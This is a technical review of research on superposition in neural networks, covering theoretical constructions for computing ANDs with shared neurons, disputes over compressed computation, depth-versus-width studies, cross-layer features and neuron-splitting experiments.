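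Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each possible connection exists with probability 0.05. A neuron then connects to about 50 features and fires for any of the 1,225 pairs among them. About 25 neurons connect to both features of a given pair, since 10,000 × 0.05² = 25. If three features are present in the input, the average readings are:

| Features of the pair that are present | Correct AND | Average reading |
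|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.05 |
| One | 0 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.007 |

Thresholding these readings at ½ gives the correct answer for nearly all of them. A layer with a dedicated neuron for each pair would need 499,500 neurons, while this one has 10,000, all of them highly polysemantic.

The errors come from other features that happen to connect to the same neurons. With four times as many neurons and half the connection probability, each pair would still share 25 neurons, but the reading of 0.10 would fall to 0.05. The required width therefore depends mainly on the permitted error ε. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of features present, the width needs to grow only as 1/ε² times a power of log n.

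The theorem raises the logarithm to the eighth power, so it is a poor guide to practical sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ n is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1, multiplying by 1/ε² gives 2.5 trillion neurons, more than one for each pair of features.

In a transformer, an MLP layer reads its features from the residual stream, where they already overlap. The construction still works, because one weight matrix can both read the features and distribute them to the neurons, but the layer needs more width to keep the additional interference small. The theorem for this case gives a width of order √n/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, while the paper's abstract gives n^(2/3).

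### What random weights already compute

Even an untrained layer makes the AND of every pair of features readable. Hänni and colleagues prove this for a wide layer with normally distributed random weights and no biases. The readout for a pair uses every neuron, counting it positively if its weights for the two features have the same sign and negatively if they have opposite signs.

We can see why this works in a simplified case where every weight is 1 or −1 and no features outside the pair are present. One group of neurons has weights with matching signs for the two features, and the other has weights with opposite signs. If only one feature is present, the average output after the ReLU is ½ in both groups. If both are present, neurons with matching signs receive 2 or −2 and output 1 on average, while neurons with opposite signs receive 0 and output 0. The difference between the groups' average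 outputs is therefore 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise.

A probe may therefore find a combination of features that the network never uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why, as Samuel Marks observed earlier, probes can read arbitrary XORs of features (one feature or the other, but not both) from language models. Probes limited to a few neurons probably have this problem less often, because the random readout is accurate only when it averages over many neurons.

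### Errors that build up from layer to layer

Readings of 1.05 and 0.10 are accurate enough if a threshold follows immediately. If they become inputs to another layer of the same kind, the errors can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by placing a correction layer after each computation layer.

The correction layer reads every feature and adds its value, with random signs, to a random set of coordinates. A few ReLU neurons per coordinate then round the total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. For totals between 0 and 1, the rounding function is

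3 ReLU(x − ⅓) − 3 ReLU(x − ⅔)

which is 0 up to ⅓ and 1 from ⅔ upwards. It turns 0.10 into 0 and 0.95 into 1, so errors smaller than ⅓ disappear.

This requirement limits how many features the layer can handle. Let m be the width, and suppose only a few features are present. Each reading then has an error of roughly 1/√m, and each coordinate receives about n/√m features. The random signs make the errors partly cancel, which leaves a total error of about

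√(n/√m) × 1/√m = √(n/m^1.5)

With a million coordinates and ten million features, the total error is about 0.1, and rounding removes it. With a billion features, the error is about 1, and rounding fails. The number of features n can therefore be at most about m^1.5, where m is the width, so the width must be at least about n^(2/3).

Rounding can also fail when three or more of the features present share a coordinate, because their sum may fall outside the range from −2 to 2. When few features are present, such collisions are rare, and each affects only a small part of a feature's code.

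By alternating the two types of layer, a network can imitate a Boolean circuit, which consists of successive layers of logic gates. Once the AND of x and y is available, other gates follow by addition. For example, OR is x + y − AND, and XOR is x + y − 2 AND. To imitate a circuit with n gates per layer and L layers, the network needs a depth of 2L and a width of about

n^(2/3) s²

where s is the largest number of features present at any stage. (The formula leaves out logarithmic factors.) For a circuit with a million gates per layer, n^(2/3) is 10,000. If two features are present at a time, the network needs a width of about 40,000. If ten are present, it needs about a million, so sharing neurons no longer saves any width.

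Hänni and colleagues also show how one MLP layer can imitate a circuit with L layers by computing ANDs of up to 2^L features directly, but its width grows exponentially with L. For a ten-layer circuit, this would involve ANDs of up to 1,024 features. A deep network avoids this growth in width because each layer can reuse the results of the one before.

### Limits of the proof

The result for deep circuits applies to features that are either on or off, and it requires only a few of them to be on at each stage. The network may also fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so it is less certain than a complete proof.

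The constructions also need features that a linear readout can recover with a small error. It is not enough for a linear boundary to separate inputs with a feature from those without it, because inputs on opposite sides can lie arbitrarily close together. Hänni and colleagues point out that two features can each be linearly separable even though no MLP layer makes their AND linearly separable.

There is little evidence that trained models contain correction layers. Hänni and colleagues cite as weak evidence a finding by Heimersheim and Mendel that small changes to GPT-2's internal values barely affect its outputs, as one would expect if later layers removed small errors. They also concede that their whole view of network computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

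### The information needed to choose the outputs

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) examines how narrow a network can be before such computations become impossible. It considers a single architecture whose weights determine which d′ ANDs it computes and in what order.

The lower bound comes from counting. The same d′ ANDs can appear in d′! different orders, and each order requires different weights. For most orders, the weights must therefore contain at least about log₂(d′!) bits, which grows as d′ log d′. For a million outputs, this is about 18 million bits.

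A network of width m has about m² weights per layer. If its depth and the number of bits per weight are fixed, its weights hold on the order of m² bits, so m must be at least of order

√(d′ log d′)

Computing a million outputs with one layer of 8-bit weights would take about 1,500 neurons. Storing which of d′ outputs are present takes only on the order of log d′ dimensions, if few are present at a time.

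The bound on the number of bits holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections, even if the network makes errors on nearly half of a chosen set of test inputs. The bound on width assumes a fixed depth, and depth can partly replace width. Ten times as many layers could hold ten times as many bits, which would reduce the minimum width by a factor of about three. The bound on bits applies to the whole family of lists, and a particular list might have a much shorter description. If the order of the outputs does not matter, this bound is slightly weaker, but the number of bits still grows at least in proportion to d′ as long as the list contains no more than half of all possible pairs.

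Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the bound, using on the order of √d′ log d′ neurons and a constant number of layers. It assigns each AND a random set of neurons, called an output channel. Each of the two input features adds 1 to every neuron in the channel, and each neuron has a bias of −1, so the channel carries 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. The network then averages over the channel, writes the result into a new random code and removes the remaining noise with thresholds. Hänni and colleagues instead assign a random set of neurons to each input feature, and the neurons shared by two sets compute the AND of those two features.

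Output channels work well for features that contribute to few outputs, but a feature that contributes to many would write to many channels and cause too much interference. Adler and Shavit therefore handle features that contribute to more than d′^(1/4) outputs separately, partly with codes tied to the inputs. The final outputs are exact, so errors don't build up when the construction is repeated over many layers.

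The basic version assumes that at most two features are present. Allowing up to s features multiplies the number of neurons by about s2ˢ log n. When s is 10, s2ˢ alone is about 10,000, so this construction depends even more on sparsity than the one with correction layers.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The two papers seem to contradict each other. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and Hänni and colleagues need a width of order √n, or about 1,000, to make all their ANDs readable. For 500 billion outputs, the formula √(d′ log d′) gives more than 4 million. (Both figures leave out constant factors, and the first also leaves out logarithms and the permitted error.)

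However, computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the weights need not specify which ANDs to compute or in which order. This is why random weights can do it. The readout selects any particular list of ANDs. Its m × d′ weights have ample room for d′ log d′ bits, and they do not count towards the layer's width.

If the next layer has to receive particular ANDs in compressed form, the choice of ANDs must instead be encoded in matrices with only m × m weights, so the lower bound on width applies. This is the case for the deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues, whose width of about n^(2/3) for n gates is above the bound of roughly √n.

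Shi and colleagues point out that a threshold at ½ turns any reading with an error below ½ into an exact answer, so the difference has little to do with whether the answers are exact or approximate.

A layer can therefore contain many more readable features than a network of the same width can select and pass on. Hänni and colleagues estimate informally that a network of width m can store and compute with about m² features, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit's bound for their tasks is m²/log m. Llama 3 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so m² is about 17 million, but neither result gives the constant needed to estimate the actual number of features.

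### Whether training finds shared solutions

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. On AND tasks, training has produced more than one type of solution. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute all pairwise ANDs and found dense circuits instead of sparse random connections. Adler and Shavit, in follow-up work with Dan Alistarh, found output channels in small networks trained on a limited set of ANDs.

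A longer dispute concerns a network that Braun and colleagues trained in 2025 to compute ReLU(x) for each of 100 features with only 50 ReLU neurons. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1. A network that computes 50 of these functions exactly and ignores the others has an average squared error of 1/12 per feature when the feature is present. When features were rare, the trained network had a lower error, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

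Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the architecture. The network placed the 100 features along fixed random directions in 1,000 dimensions and added the neurons' output to that vector through a residual connection. It then read the result along the same directions. The target was x + ReLU(x), and the residual connection was meant to supply x. But random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly, with a typical dot product of about 0.03, so the connection also mixed a little of every feature into every other. To hit the target, the neurons had to produce

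ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M cancels this mixing. The task therefore had a linear part that nobody had intended.

When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing matrix M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on rare features. A network trained with M also lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it. When random matrices replaced M, the loss fell as their entries grew to a typical size of about 0.03, then rose as they grew further. In the solution for rare features, several neurons contributed to each feature, and the outputs reached only about 70% of their correct strength. The features therefore shared neurons, but this did not show that the network was computing 100 separate functions.

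The exact mechanism is still unclear. Weights the team built from M alone beat the simple solution but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars. Even so, the advantage disappears at M = 0, which is strong evidence against the original interpretation.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then looked for conditions under which the network does compute with shared neurons. Heimersheim had also worked on both earlier studies. Shi and colleagues report that the pair removed the residual connection and kept only the 100 ReLU functions as the target. When trained on squared error, the network again computed half the functions and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and other powers from 2.5 to 8 gave similar results.

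Raising errors to a higher power in the loss gives large errors more weight relative to small ones. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 give the same total loss when squared. With the fourth power, the single error still gives 1, but the hundred small ones add up to 0.01. Sharing neurons spreads small errors over many features, while ignoring a feature causes large errors whenever it is present with a positive value.

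In the network trained on the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's pattern of activation to the neurons of another, the strongest output always moved to the second feature. They also rebuilt the network from its pattern of connections and three numbers. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, whereas ignoring half the features gave a loss 28 times the trained network's. This is good evidence that the network computes with a shared code. The code resembles the random connections of Hänni and colleagues, but the outputs are only about 81% of their proper size. The network also has only one layer, so the experiment does not test error correction.

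Networks trained with squared error can still share neurons in this way, as the absolute-value network in *Toy Models of Superposition* did. That network applies a ReLU to its outputs, which can remove negative interference. The network with 50 neurons has no ReLU on its outputs, which may explain why it needs a different loss.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similar contrast between the two losses across 400 small networks with widths of up to 400. Under squared error, interference with the best linear readout was 19 to 32 times the lowest level possible for the same number of features and dimensions. This might be expected if the networks had almost dropped some features. Under the fourth-power loss, interference was within 0.1% of the minimum.

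Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features can be present while a linear rule is still guaranteed to recover all of them. This worst-case limit was 1 under squared error, but under the fourth power of the error it rose with width from about 4.5 to 10.5. The advantage of trained codes over untrained random ones shrank as width increased, from 42% to 18% in the widest networks.

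## Depth against width in trained networks

In theory, depth can partly replace width, because each layer can build on the results of earlier ones. Testing this in trained networks requires comparing networks with different numbers of layers. Much of the evidence described as about depth comes from comparing early and late layers of a single network, which shows the effect of a layer's position rather than the number of layers.

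A layer's position in the network seems to affect how polysemantic its neurons are. Elhage and colleagues note that GoogLeNet has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) reports that the median neuron in layer4 of one network scored higher on an index of polysemanticity than three quarters of the neurons in the earlier layer3. In the Pythia language models, by contrast, early layers seemed to share neurons among features the most.

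The share of dedicated neurons can depend strongly on a layer's position without depending on the network's depth. Suppose 20% of neurons are dedicated in the first three layers of a 12-layer network and 40% in the other nine, for an average of 35%. If a 48-layer network stretches this pattern, so that its first 12 layers have 20% and the rest have 40%, its average is also 35%. If it instead has only three layers at 20% and 45 at 40%, the average rises to 39%. To predict the effect of depth, we therefore need to know how the pattern changes when layers are added.

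### Trading layers for width

In a standard transformer layer, attention uses four matrices with w² weights each, where w is the width of the residual stream. An MLP layer with 4w neurons uses two matrices with 4w² weights each. That makes 12w² weights per layer, so a model with d layers has about

P ≈ 12dw²

parameters, leaving out those that convert tokens to vectors and back. With a fixed number of parameters, doubling w leaves only a quarter of the layers. For example, 24 layers with a residual width of 1,024 and 6 layers with a residual width of 2,048 both need about 300 million parameters.

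The wider model has twice as many neurons in each MLP layer (8,192 against 4,096) but half as many in total (49,152 against 98,304). Which model can store more features therefore depends partly on whether each layer stores its features separately or several layers can store features jointly.

### Twelve parameter budgets

*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* compares 152 combinations of depth and width at twelve parameter budgets, from 0.3 million to 50 million. The models were transformers that predict web text one byte at a time. These are five of the twelve shapes with 10 million parameters:

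| Layers | Residual width | Neurons per MLP layer | Neurons in total | Test loss | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 904 | 3,336 | 3,336 | 1.359 | 4,900 |
| 4 | 456 | 1,731 | 6,924 | 1.191 | 1,200 |
| 16 | 224 | 921 | 14,736 | 1.164 | 270 |
| 20 | 212 | 734 | 14,680 | 1.160 | 270 |
| 24 | 192 | 683 | 16,392 | 1.164 | 270 |

(F is a measure of how strongly a model's outputs respond to its inputs.) Very shallow models did much worse, but between 16 and 24 layers the shape hardly mattered. The best depth was 5 layers at 1 million parameters, 20 at 10 million and 40 at 50 million. A curve fitted to all the shapes gives a preferred depth of about

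5.3 × (P / 1 million)^0.46

and the corresponding width grows as P^0.27. With ten times as many parameters, the preferred model is about 2.9 times deeper and 1.9 times wider.

A simple argument predicts something different. Suppose the loss from interference is A/w, in line with the theory of interference in the residual stream, and the loss from having too few processing steps is B/d. Substituting d = P/(12w²) gives a total of

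A/w + 12Bw²/P

which is lowest when w³ = AP/(24B). The best width and the best depth would then both grow as P^(1/3). The measured depth grows faster than that, but this does not refute the argument, because the experiment changed more than depth and width.

To match the parameter counts, the study also adjusted the number of neurons per MLP layer, so the ratio of neurons to residual width varied. Each attention head had four dimensions, so wider models had more heads. The amount of computation differed between shapes, and the study did not tune the training settings for each depth. The fitted curve extrapolates poorly to larger models. It gives about 300 layers for 6.9 billion parameters, while the Pythia model of that size has 32.

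### A gradient measure that does not count features

The study links the best shapes to superposition through F. To calculate it, one takes the matrix J of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its inputs, averages JᵀJ over examples to get a matrix G, and computes

F = √(Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ²)

The entry Gᵢⱼ is large when inputs i and j have strong effects on the outputs in similar directions. The study calls this "gradient superposition", but it differs from superposition of features, as a function with two inputs shows. If the outputs are x₁ and x₂, F is 1.4. If the only output is x₁ + x₂, the two inputs overlap completely and F is 2. If the outputs are 3x₁ and 3x₂, there is no overlap at all, yet F is 12.7. F therefore mixes overlap with the strength of the response. (The study rescales the language models' outputs, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.)

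F also depends only on what the whole model computes, so two models that compute the same function have the same F even if one uses dedicated neurons and the other polysemantic ones. A low F doesn't show that a network has learned its features well, since a model that ignores its input has an F of zero. The study also included an autoencoder trained to compress 1,000 features into two dimensions. Its loss and F both peaked at 500 training examples and then fell, but with 40,000 examples it still did slightly worse than a rule that always outputs the average training example, for which F is zero.

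Within each budget of 10 million parameters or more, the correlation between F and test loss was at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, it was −0.19 and −0.06. The high correlations depend heavily on the shallowest models. At 10 million parameters, leaving out the one-layer model reduces the correlation from 0.95 to about 0.79. F predicts loss less reliably among good shapes. At 30 million parameters, for instance, F was lowest at 20 layers, while validation loss was lowest at 32.

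The proposed explanation comes from linear regression. When a model fits random noise in directions that its training data barely constrain, its coefficients become large. The coefficients are also the derivatives of the output, so the same noise raises both the prediction error and F. Models with better shapes might similarly amplify errors less. The study presents this as an interpretation because it did not test whether changing the amplification in a language model changes its loss. The study is good evidence that shape affects loss, but it did not measure feature directions or individual neurons in these models, so it does not show whether a deeper model has more superposition.

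### Wide and deep image networks

In an earlier study, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) added layers without changing the width. They trained ResNets with 32 to 164 layers on small photographs, along with shallower ones up to ten times wider than standard. They compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which calculates how similar each pair of images is within each of two layers, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree.

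As the networks became deeper or wider, a long run of successive layers became almost identical by this measure. Most of the variation in these layers lay along a single direction, which each layer passed on to the next. Removing some of these layers hardly affected accuracy. The same pattern appeared in narrower networks when there was less training data, which suggests that it depends on a network's size relative to its data rather than on depth or width alone.

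The layers that were nearly identical to each other within a network differed from one training run to the next. The other layers had similar representations at the same relative positions in wide and deep networks, so a layer a third of the way through one network resembled a layer a third of the way through another.

Nguyen and colleagues compared 100 ResNets of 62 layers with 100 ResNets of 14 layers and twice the width. The two groups should have similar parameter counts, because the count grows with depth times width squared, and 14 × 2² is 56. Their average accuracy was about the same, but they tended to fail on different images. On ImageNet, the differences between types of image were statistically significant but tiny. Wider networks did better on structures and geological formations (74.9% against 74.6%), and deeper ones did better on consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%).

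CKA is unaffected by rotation, so it cannot show whether features line up with neurons. It also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so it could miss many rare features that overlap.

### Extra layers in language models

Language models also seem to stretch their computation over the layers they have. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained linear maps to predict the residual stream at each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from each layer of the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The predictions were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth. If the mix of dedicated and polysemantic neurons stretches in the same way, extra depth would not change the overall share of dedicated neurons, as in the first 48-layer example. But the larger model is also wider, and the maps compare residual streams, not neurons.

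In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half changed the residual stream less than those in the first half. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers but did affect the next-token prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second-half layers work largely independently. If so, the information these layers need must all be in the residual stream at the same time, and the stream's width may be a bottleneck that extra layers do not relieve. Most of these measurements used only ten maths problems, but the team found similar results in other Llama and Qwen models.

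### Features spread over several layers

Layers that work independently could also share features. Let A(h) and B(h) be what two successive MLP layers add to a residual stream vector h. If the second layer hardly uses what the first has just written, then

h + A(h) + B(h + A(h)) ≈ h + A(h) + B(h)

The right-hand side is the output of a single MLP layer containing both sets of neurons. Two layers with 4,096 neurons each could then act like one with 8,192, and a feature could use neurons from both. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) call this cross-layer superposition in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They expect it especially when a model has more layers than a computation has steps.

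If this happens, the number of neurons in one layer understates the room available for a feature, and a probe that reads only that layer's neurons may find only part of the feature. A deep, narrow model could also partly make up for its lack of width, since it has more neurons in total. Its narrower residual stream would still limit how accurately the layers can read their inputs.

A feature can also appear in many layers because one layer writes it and the residual stream carries it forward. Shi and colleagues distinguish these persistent features from those that several layers form together, and report that no one has published a limit on how many features layers can store jointly. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses the term "cross-layer superposition" to mean that a few features active at once in different layers encode one concept.

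To look for features that span layers, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads from and reconstructs several layers using one shared set of features. With the same total number of features, it achieved a lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders, so the layers share a lot of structure. However, it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. Most features were strongest in one layer and weakened, often gradually, in the layers before and after it. Their directions also drifted between layers, which suggests that the model does more than carry them forward unchanged.

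The team considers the gradual build-up consistent with cross-layer superposition but not proof of it, because one layer might produce a feature and the next might only amplify it.

Later work weakens the evidence from feature strengths. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models, including Pythia and Gemma 2 models. They hid one layer at a time from the crosscoder and measured Sₗ, the average relative change in a feature's activation when layer l was hidden. They then calculated

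(S₁ + … + S₈) / (largest Sₗ)

which is 1 if the feature depends on one layer and 8 if it depends on all eight equally. For example, if hiding one layer changes the activation by 80% and hiding any of the others changes it by 10%, the result is 1.9. The average for standard crosscoders was about 2. When the team applied the same formula to the sizes of the weights with which features reconstruct each layer, the average was above 7. A feature can therefore look evenly spread in the weights even though its activation depends mainly on one or two layers.

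This does not rule out cross-layer superposition. Several layers may build a feature together, and the crosscoder can then read the finished feature from a single layer. Demou and colleagues also roughly doubled the average by tying the weights for different layers and hiding random layers during training. That method rewards features that depend on several layers, so the increase is more informative about the crosscoder than about the language model.

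*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* relates the features of cross-layer transcoders to individual neurons. Each of these features reads from one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP output of that layer and later ones. In Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, features that did not line up with a neuron generally had more than 80% of their output weight in later layers. For a distinct group in late layers that did line up with neurons, the share was only about half. Features that look spread out within one layer may therefore also be spread over several. But this is again a measure of weights and does not show that the model itself computes the features in several layers.

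### Changing depth alone

A limited literature search found no experiment that changes only the number of layers and measures superposition. The closest controlled study, *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025), instead varies width in networks where each node of a graph repeatedly updates its vector using those of its neighbours. With 16 classes to distinguish, overlap between feature directions first fell as a layer widened, then rose at around 16 dimensions and fell again. Pertl et al. suggest that, near 16 dimensions, the network uses extra width to form new features before it separates them.

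Another experiment by Pertl and colleagues gives a reason to expect depth to matter. Networks with three layers of 16 dimensions had to use four features, namely whether a node belongs to a triangle, square, pentagon or hexagon. Sixteen dimensions have room for four perpendicular directions, but when the networks classified a graph by averaging over its nodes, at least two features had almost the same or opposite directions in 44% to 88% of runs, depending on the type of network. If we ignore the activation functions, a three-layer network can combine only information from paths of up to three steps, so its detectors for different shapes have to reuse the same short paths. More layers would provide longer paths and might separate the directions, but every network in this experiment had three layers.

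No single comparison between transformers can separate the effect of depth from the effects of both width and parameter count. Adding layers at a fixed width also adds parameters, while adding them at a fixed parameter count makes the model narrower. The Pythia family allows a comparison at fixed width. Its models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters have the same residual stream and MLP widths but have 16 and 24 layers, though they also differ in their number of attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues probed both models, so comparing their results for the two would be an easy first test.

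## More neurons for the same number of weights

Adding neurons to an ordinary layer also adds weights, so most comparisons of width also vary the number of weights. A layer with 100 inputs, 50 neurons and 10 outputs has 50 × (100 + 10) = 5,500 weights, and doubling the neurons doubles the weights to 11,000. But if each of the 100 neurons connects to only half of the inputs and outputs, the layer again has 5,500 nonzero weights. A layer's connection density is the share of its possible connections that have a nonzero weight, which is ½ here.

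Connection density could affect how neurons share features, because a neuron cannot respond to a feature whose inputs never reach it. Kong and colleagues lowered the density of small trained networks by splitting their neurons. Gao and colleagues instead trained transformers in which almost all weights are zero.

### Splitting a neuron

Kong and colleagues start with a trained network that has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They make α copies of each neuron and divide its input connections among them, so that each input reaches exactly one copy. Every copy keeps the original bias and output weights. Since the copied output weights add parameters, they set the smallest weights in the network to zero until the number of nonzero parameters matches the original. They then continue training with those weights fixed at zero, and train an unsplit network for the same total time for comparison.

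The benefit of splitting a neuron into two copies depends on how its inputs are divided between them. Suppose one neuron serves two features, A and B, each of which is present when four particular inputs are all 1. The neuron adds up the eight inputs, subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 when A alone is complete. But it also outputs 1 when two inputs from A and two from B are on, even though neither feature is present. If one copy gets A's inputs and the other gets B's, this error disappears. If each copy instead gets two inputs from each feature, a complete A gives each copy a total of 2. Two inputs from A and two from B can produce the same totals, so the error can remain.

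### Eight clauses and eight neurons

In the main example, the network has 32 inputs in eight groups of four, called clauses. It has to detect whether at least one clause is complete, which is true for half of the examples. Kong and colleagues treat each clause as a feature. They trained a network with eight neurons, then split each neuron in two, either at random or so that each clause's inputs stayed together.

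They explain the expected benefit by counting possible collisions, meaning cases where one neuron receives all the inputs of two clauses. Eight clauses form 28 pairs, and every neuron in the dense network receives every input, so there are 8 × 28 = 224 possible collisions. After a random split, each neuron receives a fraction 1/α of the inputs. If a clause has k inputs, the chance that a neuron receives all 2k inputs of a given pair is about α^(−2k). There are α times as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions changes by a factor of about

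α × α^(−2k) = α^(−(2k−1))

For α = 2 and k = 4, this is 1/128. The approximation assumes many inputs. When each neuron receives exactly 16 of 32 inputs, the factor is about 1/409, so there is only half a collision on average.

The same method gives the number of neurons that receive all four inputs of a particular clause:

| Network | Neurons | Neurons that receive a given clause whole | Possible collisions | Test accuracy |
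|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8 | 8 | 224 | 78.7% |
| Split at random | 16 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 88.7% |
| Split by clause | 16 | 8 | 96 | 99.4% |

Both kinds of split beat the dense network, but the number of collisions does not explain which one does better. Splitting by clause leaves nearly 200 times as many possible collisions as splitting at random, yet its accuracy is 11 points higher. Random splitting probably does worse because it breaks up some clauses. Each clause has a 43% chance that no neuron receives all four of its inputs, in which case several neurons have to recognise it together.

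Kong and colleagues also derive how large a network must be for random splits to preserve every clause. If the network has C clauses, the risk of losing any of them stays below ε when the original number of neurons is above

α^(k−1) ln(C/ε)

With eight clauses and a 5% risk, this is about 41 neurons, but the example has eight. So a random split can help even when the theory's conditions don't hold.

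The dense network also had enough neurons to solve the task perfectly. In the data, "true" is a number between 3 and 3.5, and "false" is a number between 0 and 0.5. The inputs of a complete clause add up to at least 12, and those of an incomplete clause to at most 11. A neuron with a weight of 1 on the clause's inputs, 0 on all others and a bias of −11 therefore fires only when the clause is complete. Eight such neurons are enough, but ordinary training did not produce them. Much as with the collisions that come from random starting weights, the neurons shared clauses because of how training went, not because there were too few neurons.

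Splitting by clause also requires knowing the features in advance, so the random split is closer to what someone could do with a real network. The clause split shows what a good pattern of connections can achieve.

### Capacity after splitting

Kong and colleagues added up the clauses' feature capacities to check whether features had become less entangled. With eight neurons and eight clauses, the total rose from 3.9 in the dense network to 7.0 after splitting by clause and 6.8 after splitting at random. With 32 clauses, it rose from 7.7 to 16.9 and 13.8, respectively.

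Total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons, so the figure of 16.9 implies that each neuron had more than two copies, presumably four. A layer with 32 neurons has more capacity than one with eight even if the features' directions are random. The expected total for n random directions in m dimensions is about

n / (1 + (n − 1)/m)

For eight features, this value rises from 4.3 with eight neurons to 6.6 with 32, and for 32 features it rises from 6.6 to 16.3. The measured increases are close to these values, so most of the gain in capacity could come just from having more dimensions. That still supports the idea that extra neurons reduce interference, but it doesn't show that training arranged the features especially well.

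Kong and colleagues also found that the weight vectors of different neurons became closer to perpendicular. The splitting itself causes part of this change. Two copies of the same neuron share no inputs, so their input weights are exactly perpendicular before further training.

Accuracy improved most when the network had few neurons for its number of clauses. With eight neurons, the gain grew until there were about 16 clauses and then levelled off. Kong and colleagues suggest that it levelled off because the network could no longer separate all the clauses, even with the extra neurons. When they added a trainable layer before the neurons, the gain varied less with the number of clauses. With this layer, random splits raised accuracy from 86.8% to 92.9% for four clauses and from 76.6% to 84.0% for 32.

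### Image classifiers

Kong and colleagues then applied the method to images. In most of these tests, they used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, to turn each image into a vector, and they trained and split only the small classifier that received this vector. For FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the classifier received the pixels directly.

| Task | Neurons before splitting | Dense accuracy | Accuracy after random splits |
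|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, 10 classes | 3 | 63.5% | 79.8% |
| | 10 | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| | 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% |
| | 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 3 | 38.5% | 60.3% |
| | 16 | 88.6% | 89.2% |

The large gains occur in networks with far fewer neurons than classes. On CIFAR-100, the gain almost disappears at 128 neurons. With ten neurons, the gain from random splits rose from about 0.8 points with 40 CIFAR classes to 5.9 points with 100. These results support the view that splitting helps most when many features share few neurons, although the number of classes is only a rough guide to the number of features.

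Grouping inputs by their pattern of weights usually worked no better than splitting them at random, so the grouping method probably did not find the true features. In a test with a small convolutional network trained together with the classifier, the dense version with four neurons scored 1.0%, the same as guessing among 100 classes. Splitting by weight pattern raised this to as much as 30.9%. This gain came from getting a failed network to train, which is different from reducing interference in a network that already works.

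A control experiment tested how much of the gain depends on giving each copy different inputs. It kept the same number of neurons and nonzero weights but drew each copy's inputs independently, so copies could share inputs. With eight original neurons on CIFAR-100, the dense network scored 57.8%, the overlapping version 64.8% and the ordinary split 65.8%, so most of the gain remained without separate inputs. With 32 neurons, however, the overlapping version scored 76.0%, below the dense network's 76.4%, while the ordinary split scored 77.1%.

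Kong and colleagues conclude that separate inputs are essential because they reduce collisions. But their collision formula assumes independent draws, so it describes the overlapping version better than the ordinary split. Separate inputs may also help because independent draws throw away trained weights. With two copies, a quarter of each neuron's inputs reach neither copy.

Jermyn and colleagues found that removing connections at random was a poor use of computation in their toy network. The inputs may explain the different results. Each of their features was spread over all 64 input numbers, so a neuron with fewer connections read every feature less accurately. A clause depends on only four inputs, so a neuron that receives those four loses no information about it.

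Kong and colleagues present the method as a way to study interference rather than for practical use. On CIFAR-100, a 32-neuron network split four ways matched a dense one with about 1.2 times as many nonzero weights, a modest saving. They did not test transformers.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, typically with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. Each step could still change any weight, so a zeroed weight could return if an update made it large enough. The share of weights they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

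The limit also covered biases and token embeddings. A table that helps predict the next token from the current one alone stayed dense, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs of tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the goal as a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

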